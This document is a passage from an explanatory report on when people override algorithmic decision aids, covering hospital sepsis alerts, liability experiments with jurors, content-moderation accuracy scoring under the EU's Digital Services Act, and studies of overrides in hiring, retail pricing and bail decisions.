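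A simpler change would help measure the pressure on call screeners. According to Cheng and colleagues, screeners are supposed to form their recommendation before they run the tool. If the software saved that first recommendation and recorded the screener's reason for any later change, the county could see how often the score changed a screener's mind and how often a screener felt, like the one in 2021, that they had no choice.

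## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: who may overrule the alarm, and who is blamed

Supervisors in Allegheny County can override a high-risk flag on their own authority if they explain why. In some hospitals, a nurse who thinks a computer's sepsis alarm is wrong first has to persuade a doctor, and any delay is dangerous if the alarm is right. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 1.7 million Americans develop it each year and up to 270,000 die, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*.

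### What an alert sets in motion

Many hospitals run software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis. Some of it applies fixed rules. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), instructions for nurses, describes an alert that appears when the record shows at least one sign of organ failure and at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body. Other software predicts sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the medical records company Epic, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alert.

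The alert prompts staff to start a standard protocol. They measure lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen, take blood cultures to look for bacteria, give antibiotics quickly, and give fluids through a vein. Some hospitals show a pop-up that staff must acknowledge before they can continue working, and others page a team to the bedside. A nurse or doctor overrides the alert by deciding not to take the next step.

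### Two nurses' accounts

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 about a sepsis alert for a patient with leukemia. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not taken the leukemia into account. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the interview, she said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his bill. The test was negative for sepsis.

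UC Davis disputes her description of the rules. It told the newspaper that it recommends steps such as the blood test but does not require them, and that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use her judgment and contact the doctor. It said nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

In both versions the nurse calls a doctor, but they differ on whether she needs the doctor's permission and what happens to her if she is wrong. The hospital's exception for blatant lapses may worry nurses more than the hospital intends, since skipping a blood test could look like one if the patient turns out to have sepsis. The written protocol would show whether nurses need permission, and disciplinary records would show whether the hospital has punished anyone.

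In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, describes an elderly woman who arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure and set off a sepsis alert. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told him to follow the protocol and start fluids. Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the extra fluid might build up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart says he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

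An earlier Associated Press version of the story, *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025), reports instead that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the doctor intervened. In both versions, the supervising nurse insisted on the protocol and a doctor changed the treatment. A hospital spokesperson told Scientific American that they could not comment on a specific case but said AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of the hospital's care teams. Neither article reports that the hospital disciplined Hart.

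Both accounts are nurses' recollections, and no published record confirms either one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists Hart's case, but it relies on the Scientific American article and names no developer for the software. Beebe is also a representative of the California Nurses Association, a union that has campaigned on the issue.

A survey by National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the US, suggests that other nurses have had similar experiences. Of 1,042 nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all. The union has a stake in these results, since it demands in its *National Nurse magazine* (2024) that nurses be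 free to override AI without the threat of discipline. Some lawmakers have proposed bills that include this protection.

### Why hospitals enforce the protocol

Sepsis can kill within hours, and its early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. The risk of death rises by about 8% for each hour treatment is delayed, according to the study of medical trainees. If a hospital let every nurse wait until she was convinced a patient had sepsis, some patients would die whom a quick blood test and antibiotics could have saved.

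There is also evidence that alerts help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which pools results from many studies, found that patients were 22% less likely to die in emergency departments that used electronic alerts. Staff there were more likely to complete each step of sepsis treatment. The alerts may not explain all of the improvement, because hospitals that install them may improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time.

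Medicare also tracks how consistently hospitals complete the steps of sepsis care, using a measure called SEP-1. Hospitals that do not submit their quality data or meet the other requirements of Medicare's quality reporting program lose a quarter of their annual payment increase, according to CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare. A low score does not trigger this penalty. But managers whose sepsis figures go to the government still have a reason to prefer that staff complete the checklist, even when a nurse has good grounds for an exception.

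### How often the alerts are right

The first version of Epic's model, released in 2018, performed poorly in several outside studies. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested it in two county emergency departments. The model flagged only 14.7% of sepsis cases in the six hours before they began, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis began.

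Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They measured how often each version gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than one who did not. The new version did so 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, and the old one 65% to 84%. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organizations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

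Even the new model is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

At the University of Michigan, where that share was lowest, 10,000 visits would include about 410 patients with sepsis. The model would flag about 250 of them and miss 160, and it would also flag about 1,600 patients who did not have sepsis. A nurse who dismissed every alert there would be right 87% of the time but would dismiss the alerts for all 250 patients who needed treatment.

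The right response therefore depends on what the next step would do to the patient. If a flagged patient has a 13% chance of sepsis, a blood test is worth doing as long as missing a case is at least seven times as bad as testing someone needlessly, which it surely is for most patients. Even if Beebe's knowledge of her patient lowered the chance to 2%, the test would be worth doing if a missed case was 49 times as bad. Her hospital could reasonably want the blood drawn even though she was probably right about the alert. Hart's case differs because the fluids themselves could have seriously harmed his patient. A protocol could make the tests the default and still let any nurse who sees a specific danger withhold a treatment until a doctor has looked.

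The new model can also alert staff to cases they have not yet recognized. Depending on the site, its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a doctor ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures. But the study may overstate the model's accuracy. It counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to do both. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

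### What nurses and doctors do with the alerts

Some hospital staff like these systems. For *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (2024), Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues interviewed five nurses and five resident doctors at a Chicago hospital that used the first version of Epic's sepsis system. Four of the nurses and two of the doctors viewed it positively. All five people who saw an alert once a day or less liked it, but only one of the five who saw alerts more often did.

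The clinicians said they dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, interrupted urgent work or concerned a patient already being checked for sepsis. They complained that the system did not explain clearly why an alert had appeared and that they could not reopen an alert after closing it. Both problems made it harder for nurses to discuss alerts with doctors. A nurse who needs a doctor's approval to override an alert will find it harder to justify the override if she cannot say what triggered the alert.

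Some hospitals ask for the nurse's judgment as part of the process. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where each automatic alert leads to a second check by the bedside nurse. The team gathers at the bedside only if the nurse's score is high enough. In one group of patients, nurses completed 503 checks and called for a team in 40 cases (8%). In another, they did so in 12 of 532 cases (2.2%). Nurses rejected nearly every alert they checked, using the same form they would have used to agree. In a survey, 72% of the unit's nurses said the bedside meetings benefited patients.

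This design depends on nurses doing the checks, but they completed a check for only 57% of the 1,820 alerts across the two groups. The screening results also do not show whether the children whose alerts the nurses rejected were free of sepsis.

Doctors at five hospitals in Maryland and the District of Columbia also rejected many alerts from TREWS, a system developed by Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of about 32,000 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38%. The system caught 82% of the sepsis cases that researchers later identified. When staff confirmed an alert within three hours, the first antibiotic order came nearly two hours sooner than when they confirmed it later, dismissed it or never responded. The comparison adjusts for how sick the patients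 were, but the quickly confirmed cases may still have been easier to recognize. One proposed reason for the high response rate is that TREWS showed doctors which factors had triggered each alert.

### How jurors judge a doctor who rejects AI advice

Even if a hospital never punishes an override, a doctor may worry about being sued. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the original version of the chemotherapy experiment that Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated. Tobia and colleagues ran it in March 2020. They recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356, having excluded most of the others for failing comprehension checks. As in the later version, participants rated the doctor's reasonableness out of 7. The unusual dose was five times the standard one.

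The table compares the American ratings from 2020 with those from the repeat in 2023.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | 2020 rating | 2023 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Follows | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose | Follows | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of following the AI. In 2020, following it added 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor had followed the AI. A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose therefore lost both amounts. A doctor who rejected advice to give the unusual dose gained 0.68 points for the standard treatment but lost 1.22 for going against the AI, so her rating was slightly lower than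 if she had followed it.

By 2023, following the AI added only 0.42 points, and giving the standard dose added 0.29. When the AI's advice was unusual, these effects nearly cancelled out, and Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between following and rejecting it. The same was true of German doctors and German members of the public. Rejecting the AI clearly raises a doctor's judged liability when it recommends standard care. When it recommends something unusual, rejecting it doesn't protect the doctor, but in the newer study it added little or no liability either.

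The effect might have been smaller in 2023 because Americans had become less impressed by medical AI, but the two studies also worded the question differently. Neither reproduced a full trial, in which jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case.

A sepsis protocol is standard care, so a doctor who overrides an alert is in a similar position to the one who rejected the standard dose. Jurors might judge her differently if she can show that the standard treatment was wrong for her patient, as fluids may have been for Hart's patient, but the doctor in the experiments had no such reason.

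### Radiologists who miss what an AI found

In the chemotherapy experiments, the AI recommended a treatment. Radiologists more often use AI that flags possible abnormalities on a scan, which is closer to what a sepsis alert does. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or cancer. Some participants read that no AI was involved, others that an AI had also missed the problem, and others that an AI had found it. Some of those who read about an AI also learned how often it was wrong.

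The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
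| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist looked worse when she contradicted a correct AI than when she had no AI, but missing the problem along with the AI made no significant difference. In the brain bleed case, her chance of losing the lawsuit is 46% higher after overriding the AI than after agreeing with it, so a radiologist who cared only about losing the lawsuit would have a delta of about 0.46 in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

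Telling people about false alarms removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case, but most of it remained in the cancer case. Sepsis alerts have a much worse false-alarm record than the AI in this experiment. At the thresholds Wong and colleagues used, 74% to 87% of the patients Epic's new model flagged did not have sepsis. A nurse or doctor accused of ignoring an alert would presumably want the jury to know that, though these experiments did not test a sepsis case.

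Whether radiologists read a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how much they are blamed for a mistake. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had also read it beforehand without the AI. She made the same mistake in both versions. A hospital could adopt the two-reading routine to protect its radiologists and reduce automation bias, but reading each scan twice takes time.

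Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks radiologists avoid disagreeing with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then undergo more follow-up scans and tests, which bring anxiety and expense. Patients are less likely to sue over an unnecessary scan than over a missed illness, so fear of lawsuits mostly discourages doctors from overriding an AI that flags a problem.

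No one knows how closely such fears match real verdicts, because most malpractice cases settle out of court. But American law generally holds the doctor responsible whether or not she used AI, and software companies face little liability, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). The company that makes an overcautious tool therefore faces few consequences when a doctor is afraid to override it.

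### Medication alerts that take one click to dismiss

Overriding can also be too easy. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may warn that the drug interacts with another one or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can often dismiss the warning with one click. Doctors override most of these alerts, often rightly. A patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble, or the "allergy" in the record may have been an upset stomach.

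Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* called drug interaction and allergy alerts "good to know" but said these alerts often did not change their actions. Other alerts were technically accurate but irrelevant to the patient, often because the software did not account for information already in the record. The clinicians often cited sepsis alerts as an example of unhelpful alerts.

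A hospital can't tell from a 95% override rate alone whether its doctors are judging medication alerts for themselves or dismissing them unread. Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts a week, five of which warn of real danger. If she reads them all, heeds those five and dismisses the rest, her override rate is 95%. A colleague who gets the same alerts, heeds five at random and dismisses the rest unread has the same rate, but on average he will heed one dangerous warning every four weeks and dismiss the other 19.

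Requiring a doctor's approval or a written reason for every override would slow down a careless doctor, but it would also make a careful one justify 95 correct decisions a week. The hospital could switch off the warnings that almost never matter and ask for a reason only when an alert concerns a serious danger. To find out whether a doctor is careless or careful, it would need a pharmacist to review a sample of the alerts that doctor dismissed.

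## Content moderation: accuracy scores and daily quotas

Social media companies check samples of their moderators' decisions, and moderators' jobs can depend on the resulting accuracy score. The score measures agreement with an official answer, so a moderator who judges a post correctly loses points when the official answer is wrong.

### How a post reaches a moderator

Software takes down most of what a large platform removes. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025, not counting ads and Marketplace listings, and 81% of those removals were automated, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The share was over 99% for spam but only 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement, presumably because threats are harder to tell from jokes than spam is from ordinary posts.

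Other posts go to human moderators, either because Meta's software picks them for review or because users report them. The software moves a post up the queue if the likely violation is serious, if the post is spreading fast, or if it probably breaks the rules. The moderator decides what to do and records which rule the post broke. Meta uses these labels to train the software.

A moderator who leaves up a post that software has flagged as a violation is overriding the software. A post's presence in the review queue is a weaker sign of a violation, but a moderator who knows how the software chooses posts for the queue has some reason to expect one. In a 2023 report to California's attorney general, YouTube wrote that after software detects a possible violation, moderators may review the content to "confirm the decision".

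Employers can grade moderators on both speed and accuracy. For example, a quota of 420 posts in seven working hours leaves one minute for each post. A time limit favours whichever decision is quicker, as at Cigna. To measure accuracy, an auditor can recheck a sample of decisions against the platform's policy. An employer could also compare each decision with most colleagues' decision on the same post, or with the software's label.

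The companies score moderators to keep decisions consistent. Meta has around 40,000 people working on safety and security and uses contractors for some of its content review. If nobody checked reviewers' work, two users could post the same sentence and get different results depending on who reviewed it. Meta therefore audits random samples of decisions by moderators and algorithms against its expectations for enforcing its policies. But auditors must also use judgment, and *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) points out that they may disagree.

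### Losing marks for the right answer

A hypothetical moderator has to get 98% of her audited decisions right. Her auditor checks 50 a week, so she is allowed one mistake. Software flags a post in which a woman repeats a racist insult that a stranger shouted at her. The platform's rules allow people to quote an insult in order to condemn it, so the moderator leaves the post up. The auditor notices only the insult and marks her decision wrong, which uses up her one allowed mistake for the week.

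The following week she gets a similar post. She is 90% sure that the rules allow it, but she now thinks there is a 70% chance the auditor would want it removed. If she cares only about her score, she removes it. If she also cares about the user, and getting the post right is worth w marks to her, then leaving it up is worth 0.9w + 0.3 and removing it is worth 0.1w + 0.7. She leaves it up only if w is more than 0.5. When she could lose her job over one more lost mark, w may be far below 0.5.

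Unlike the reviewer in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, this moderator can lose marks for correct overrides. If w were below 0.4, she would remove the post even if she were certain that the rules allowed it.

She could dispute the mark, but she had one minute per post, so a 20-minute dispute would put her 20 posts behind. In a report on outsourced moderation, New York University's Stern School of Business found that disputes with quality-control reviewers took up moderators' time and attention and soured the atmosphere at work.

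Whether an accuracy score discourages overrides depends on who sets the official answer. Suppose software flags 100 posts, 20 of them wrongly, and everyone agrees that the other 80 break the rules. The table compares a moderator who overrides all 20 wrong flags with one who accepts every flag without reading the posts.

| Who sets the official answer | Score for catching every wrong flag | Score for accepting every flag |
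|---|---|---|
| Someone who is always right | 100% | 80% |
| An auditor who catches 12 of the 20 wrong flags | 92% | 88% |
| A majority of three colleagues, each of whom catches 40% of wrong flags | 87% | 93% |
| The software | 80% | 100% |

If the auditor's decisions count as correct, the careful moderator still outscores the careless one, but both score well below 98%. To score 100%, a moderator would have to make the same eight mistakes as the auditor. If the colleagues' majority decision counts as correct, accepting every flag scores higher than reviewing carefully. When the colleagues make their mistakes independently, the majority catches only about 7 of the 20 wrong flags, and the careful moderator loses 13 marks on the rest. If the software's label counts as correct, the accuracy score is the same as adherence.

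If 98 of every 100 flagged posts broke the rules, a moderator who removed everything in the queue would score 98% for accuracy, even if the auditor made no mistakes.

### Accuracy targets at Facebook's contractors

The best-known accounts of accuracy targets date from 2019, when the technology website The Verge investigated Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix and Tampa. In the first investigation, Newton (2019) described Phoenix employees who developed symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress after leaving. According to Vice, some of Cognizant's moderators said the company could fire them if their "accuracy rate" was too low.

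In Tampa, the target was 98%, and many moderators apparently could not meet it, according to a summary of the findings in SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019). The site as a whole also regularly missed the target, according to a summary in Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, a local newspaper.

These scores measured how accurately moderators enforced Facebook's Community Standards, which kept changing. They are evidence of pressure to conform to a policy, but they do not show that anyone was marked down for disagreeing with software. A missed target also does not show whether the moderators were careless, the rules were unclear or the auditors were wrong.

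After the first investigation, Facebook promised to standardize its contracts with such companies and to ask more of them. In *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019), it also announced a meeting for its contractors' leaders, with sessions on quality, wellness and resilience. More support might make a target easier to live with, but disagreeing with an auditor would still lower a moderator's accuracy score.

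### Volunteers graded against a consensus

Volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, provide evidence that such grading changes decisions. In the platform's Community Notes programme, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. An algorithm combines the ratings into a final status for each note. In September 2022, the platform began scoring raters on whether their ratings matched that status. New contributors had to reach a minimum score before they could write notes.

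*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by 1,202 people before and after 1 October 2022. The correlation between a person's rating of a note and how well the note fitted their usual viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters with minority viewpoints also moved towards the majority, and the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

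This is consistent with people starting to rate notes the way they thought the majority would, and avoiding notes that might lose them points. But the platform also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October. The raters were unpaid and risked losing only a privilege, whereas employed moderators can lose their jobs and usually cannot skip difficult posts.

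Alimohammadi and colleagues model a rater who reports a weighted average of her own view and the consensus she expects. If she would give a note 8 out of 10, expects a consensus of 2 and weights the two equally, she reports 5. A moderator who must either remove a post or leave it up cannot average the two, so she acts on her own view until the pressure to conform is strong enough that she follows the expected consensus instead.

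They also propose judging raters by how consistent their ratings are, after allowing for their usual viewpoint, rather than how often they agree with the majority. A rater who regularly disagrees for stable reasons would then keep her influence. When they tried this on past data, the median error in predicting the next week's ratings was 28% lower, though the mean error was only 6% lower. An employer could not rely on consistency alone, because a moderator can misread a rule the same way every time.

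### Fewer moderators, and more checking of AI

Meta and TikTok have since handed much of this work to AI. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI already did half of Meta's content review. Meta's moderation workforce for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in August, according to the newsletter writer Drecksler (2026).

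TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in its August 2026 disclosure, 41% fewer than in October 2024. In the first half of 2026, automation made 94.1% of its removals without human review (Social Media Today, 2026). Some dismissed moderators are contesting the cuts (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). TikTok and Meta are also moving some of the work out of Ireland and Spain, where hundreds of people have been laid off, so AI does not account for every lost job (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*).

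Many of the remaining people check the software's work. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written by three Meta employees, automation now makes nearly all decisions in the areas it covers unless the law requires a person, and people sample those decisions to estimate how many were right. A checker who marks a removal as wrong is disagreeing with the software after it has acted. If her employer penalizes her for that, she may approve bad removals, which would inflate the platform's published accuracy.

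Shared mistakes can inflate the figure even without pressure. Agarwal and colleagues note that the checkers share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure, so both can misread a rule in the same way. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure how common violating posts are, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

Meta defends the change by saying that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that "skeleton teams" now handle what remains (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be true, because average accuracy over millions of mostly easy posts can improve while accuracy on the difficult ones gets worse. Meta, as quoted, also doesn't say who decided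 what counted as a mistake.

### What the Digital Services Act discloses

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, does not specify how many moderators a platform needs. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, explained that platforms must enforce their rules in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner, and that they may automate the work if they are open about it. When a user complains about a decision, Article 20 of the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise the response and bars the platform from relying on automation alone.

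The largest platforms must publish transparency reports twice a year, and since early 2026 they have used a common template (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). In it, they report accuracy, precision and recall for posts that software removes, along with the method behind each figure. Precision is the share of removals that were right, and recall is the share of violating posts that the software removed. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the rules don't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia explain why the ordinary definition misleads in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023). If one post in 100 breaks the rules, software that removes nothing is 99% accurate by that definition.

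Before the template took effect, Meta reported an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automatically removed content that it later restored. In the first half of 2025, the rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 10.7% in English. Meta cautions that not every restored post had been removed by mistake and that it does not restore every post it wrongly removed.

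TikTok also used the outcomes of users' appeals to assess its automation (TikTok, 2023). It later announced that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025). For the second half, it said 97.6% of automated decisions had been "confirmed as correct", a measure it called precision (Social Media Today). The lower number may reflect the different measure rather than worse software.

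None of these figures measures how often moderators overrule the software. If software flags a post and a moderator leaves it up, there is no removal to reverse, so the overturn rate does not change. The template also includes the share of decisions that were fully or partly automated, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, but a partly automated decision could be one where the moderator agreed without looking.

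Even basic data about automation can be unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports from eight platforms that used the new template and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all of them. It also cites earlier research which found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported extensive fully automated moderation but did not describe those actions as fully automated in the EU's public database.

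The data on complaints come closer, but they mix human and automated decisions. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users contested through internal complaints, according to the European Commission. On Facebook in early 2025, software made 94% of nudity removals, and the number of restored posts equalled 55% of complaints about those removals. For bullying removals, most of which involved people, the figure was 17%. The difference might mean that people make fewer mistakes than software, that a second reviewer is reluctant to contradict the first on a matter of judgment, or that users complain about different kinds of mistake.

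A platform that bases its accuracy figure on complaints can raise that figure by rejecting more complaints. If it removes a million posts and restores 50,000 after complaints, its reported accuracy is 95%. If it grants only 20,000 of the same complaints, its reported accuracy rises to 98%, although it has removed the same posts and leaves more of its mistakes uncorrected.

Agarwal and colleagues propose treating the number of reversals as a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If a platform promises an error rate of at most 3% and then reverses 47,000 of a million removals, it has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were themselves unjustified. This works even if few users complain, because mistakes that nobody reports would only add to the total. But the DSA does not require platforms to set such a target in advance.

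Meta could publish how often its moderators reject the software's flags, since it already uses their decisions to reassess many of its classifiers. The rejection rate would still depend on how Meta grades its moderators. If they rejected all 20 wrong flags in the earlier example, or 20% of the total, the software would appear to be right 80% of the time. If they rejected only seven because they feared for their scores, it would appear to be right 93% of the time.

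## When overriding made results worse

Moderators who fear for their scores correct fewer of the software's mistakes, but they also make fewer new mistakes by overruling it when it is right. An employer who discourages overrides can argue that the second effect matters more. Reviewers misread files, do favours for people they know and get tired, and two applicants with identical records can get different decisions because different people reviewed them.

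This kind of inconsistency did measurable harm in Kentucky's bail courts. Albright found that judges varied in how often they followed the new lenient recommendations, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, an earlier version of the study attributed the growing gap to judges in whiter counties following the recommendations more often and to judges overriding low and moderate risk predictions more often for Black defendants. If every judge had followed every recommendation, people with the same score would have been treated the same, though any unfairness in the scores would have remained.

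### Hiring against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The median worker stayed only 99 days, and the companies paid for training during the first several weeks. The companies began using an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

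The study then looked at exceptions, where a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red one over either. It divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number she could have made. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. She has passed over seven greens for that yellow, which counts as seven exceptions. The most she could have made is 40, by hiring four yellows and passing over ten greens for each. Her rate is therefore 7/40, or 17.5%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

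A manager might make an exception because she learned something in the interview, or because she is biased or mistaken. When one manager's exception rate was a standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher than another's at the same location, her hires stayed about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only because they had good information, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer.

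The data recorded hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely. They also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over and hired in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and about 4% longer than the yellows, though the 4% estimate is imprecise. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. At the six companies that measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people.

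This is good evidence that many exceptions were mistakes, but none of the companies tested a limit on them. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a limit could demoralize managers and would hurt those who do have useful information. The jobs were also simple, and the managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Overrides in shops

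A car parts retailer let merchants override its data-driven stocking tool in a field experiment. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for products with growing sales. New parts have short sales histories, so the merchants probably knew things about them that weren't in the tool's data. Banning all overrides because of the average loss would have blocked the profitable ones too.

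*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the fashion retailer Zalando blocked managers' overrides without telling them. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando. The company's algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can cut the price further. Managers always propose the same discount for every country, which ignores differences in demand, but they may spot a trend before it appears in the data.

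The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and included only the half of overrides that Zalando's software expected to do worst. Blocking a random selection of these for 15 days raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is probably so large in percentage terms because these products earned little profit with the managers' discounts.

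The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of quality. This had no significant effect on profit. Among the products that managers had tried to discount, blocking the better half of the overrides, as ranked by the software, reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase profit, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure.

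Both experiments measured real profits, and random selection makes it unlikely that the blocked products differed in some other way. But two weeks is a short time in fashion. Managers often discount a product because the company has too much of it, and the experiments could not show whether Zalando later had to sell the leftover stock even more cheaply.

### Bail judges

In bail cases, a court learns whether a defendant would behave well only if the judge releases him. Angelova and colleagues had to work around this to compare 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the algorithm that advised them. The judges decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, overriding 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

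The court assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases indicate how often such defendants get into trouble when released. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from these judges to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had made the decisions. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge did not look less accurate just because she was more lenient.

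On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges, though that share is uncertain, did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, but if it is real, the people the judges jailed were on average safer than the people they released.

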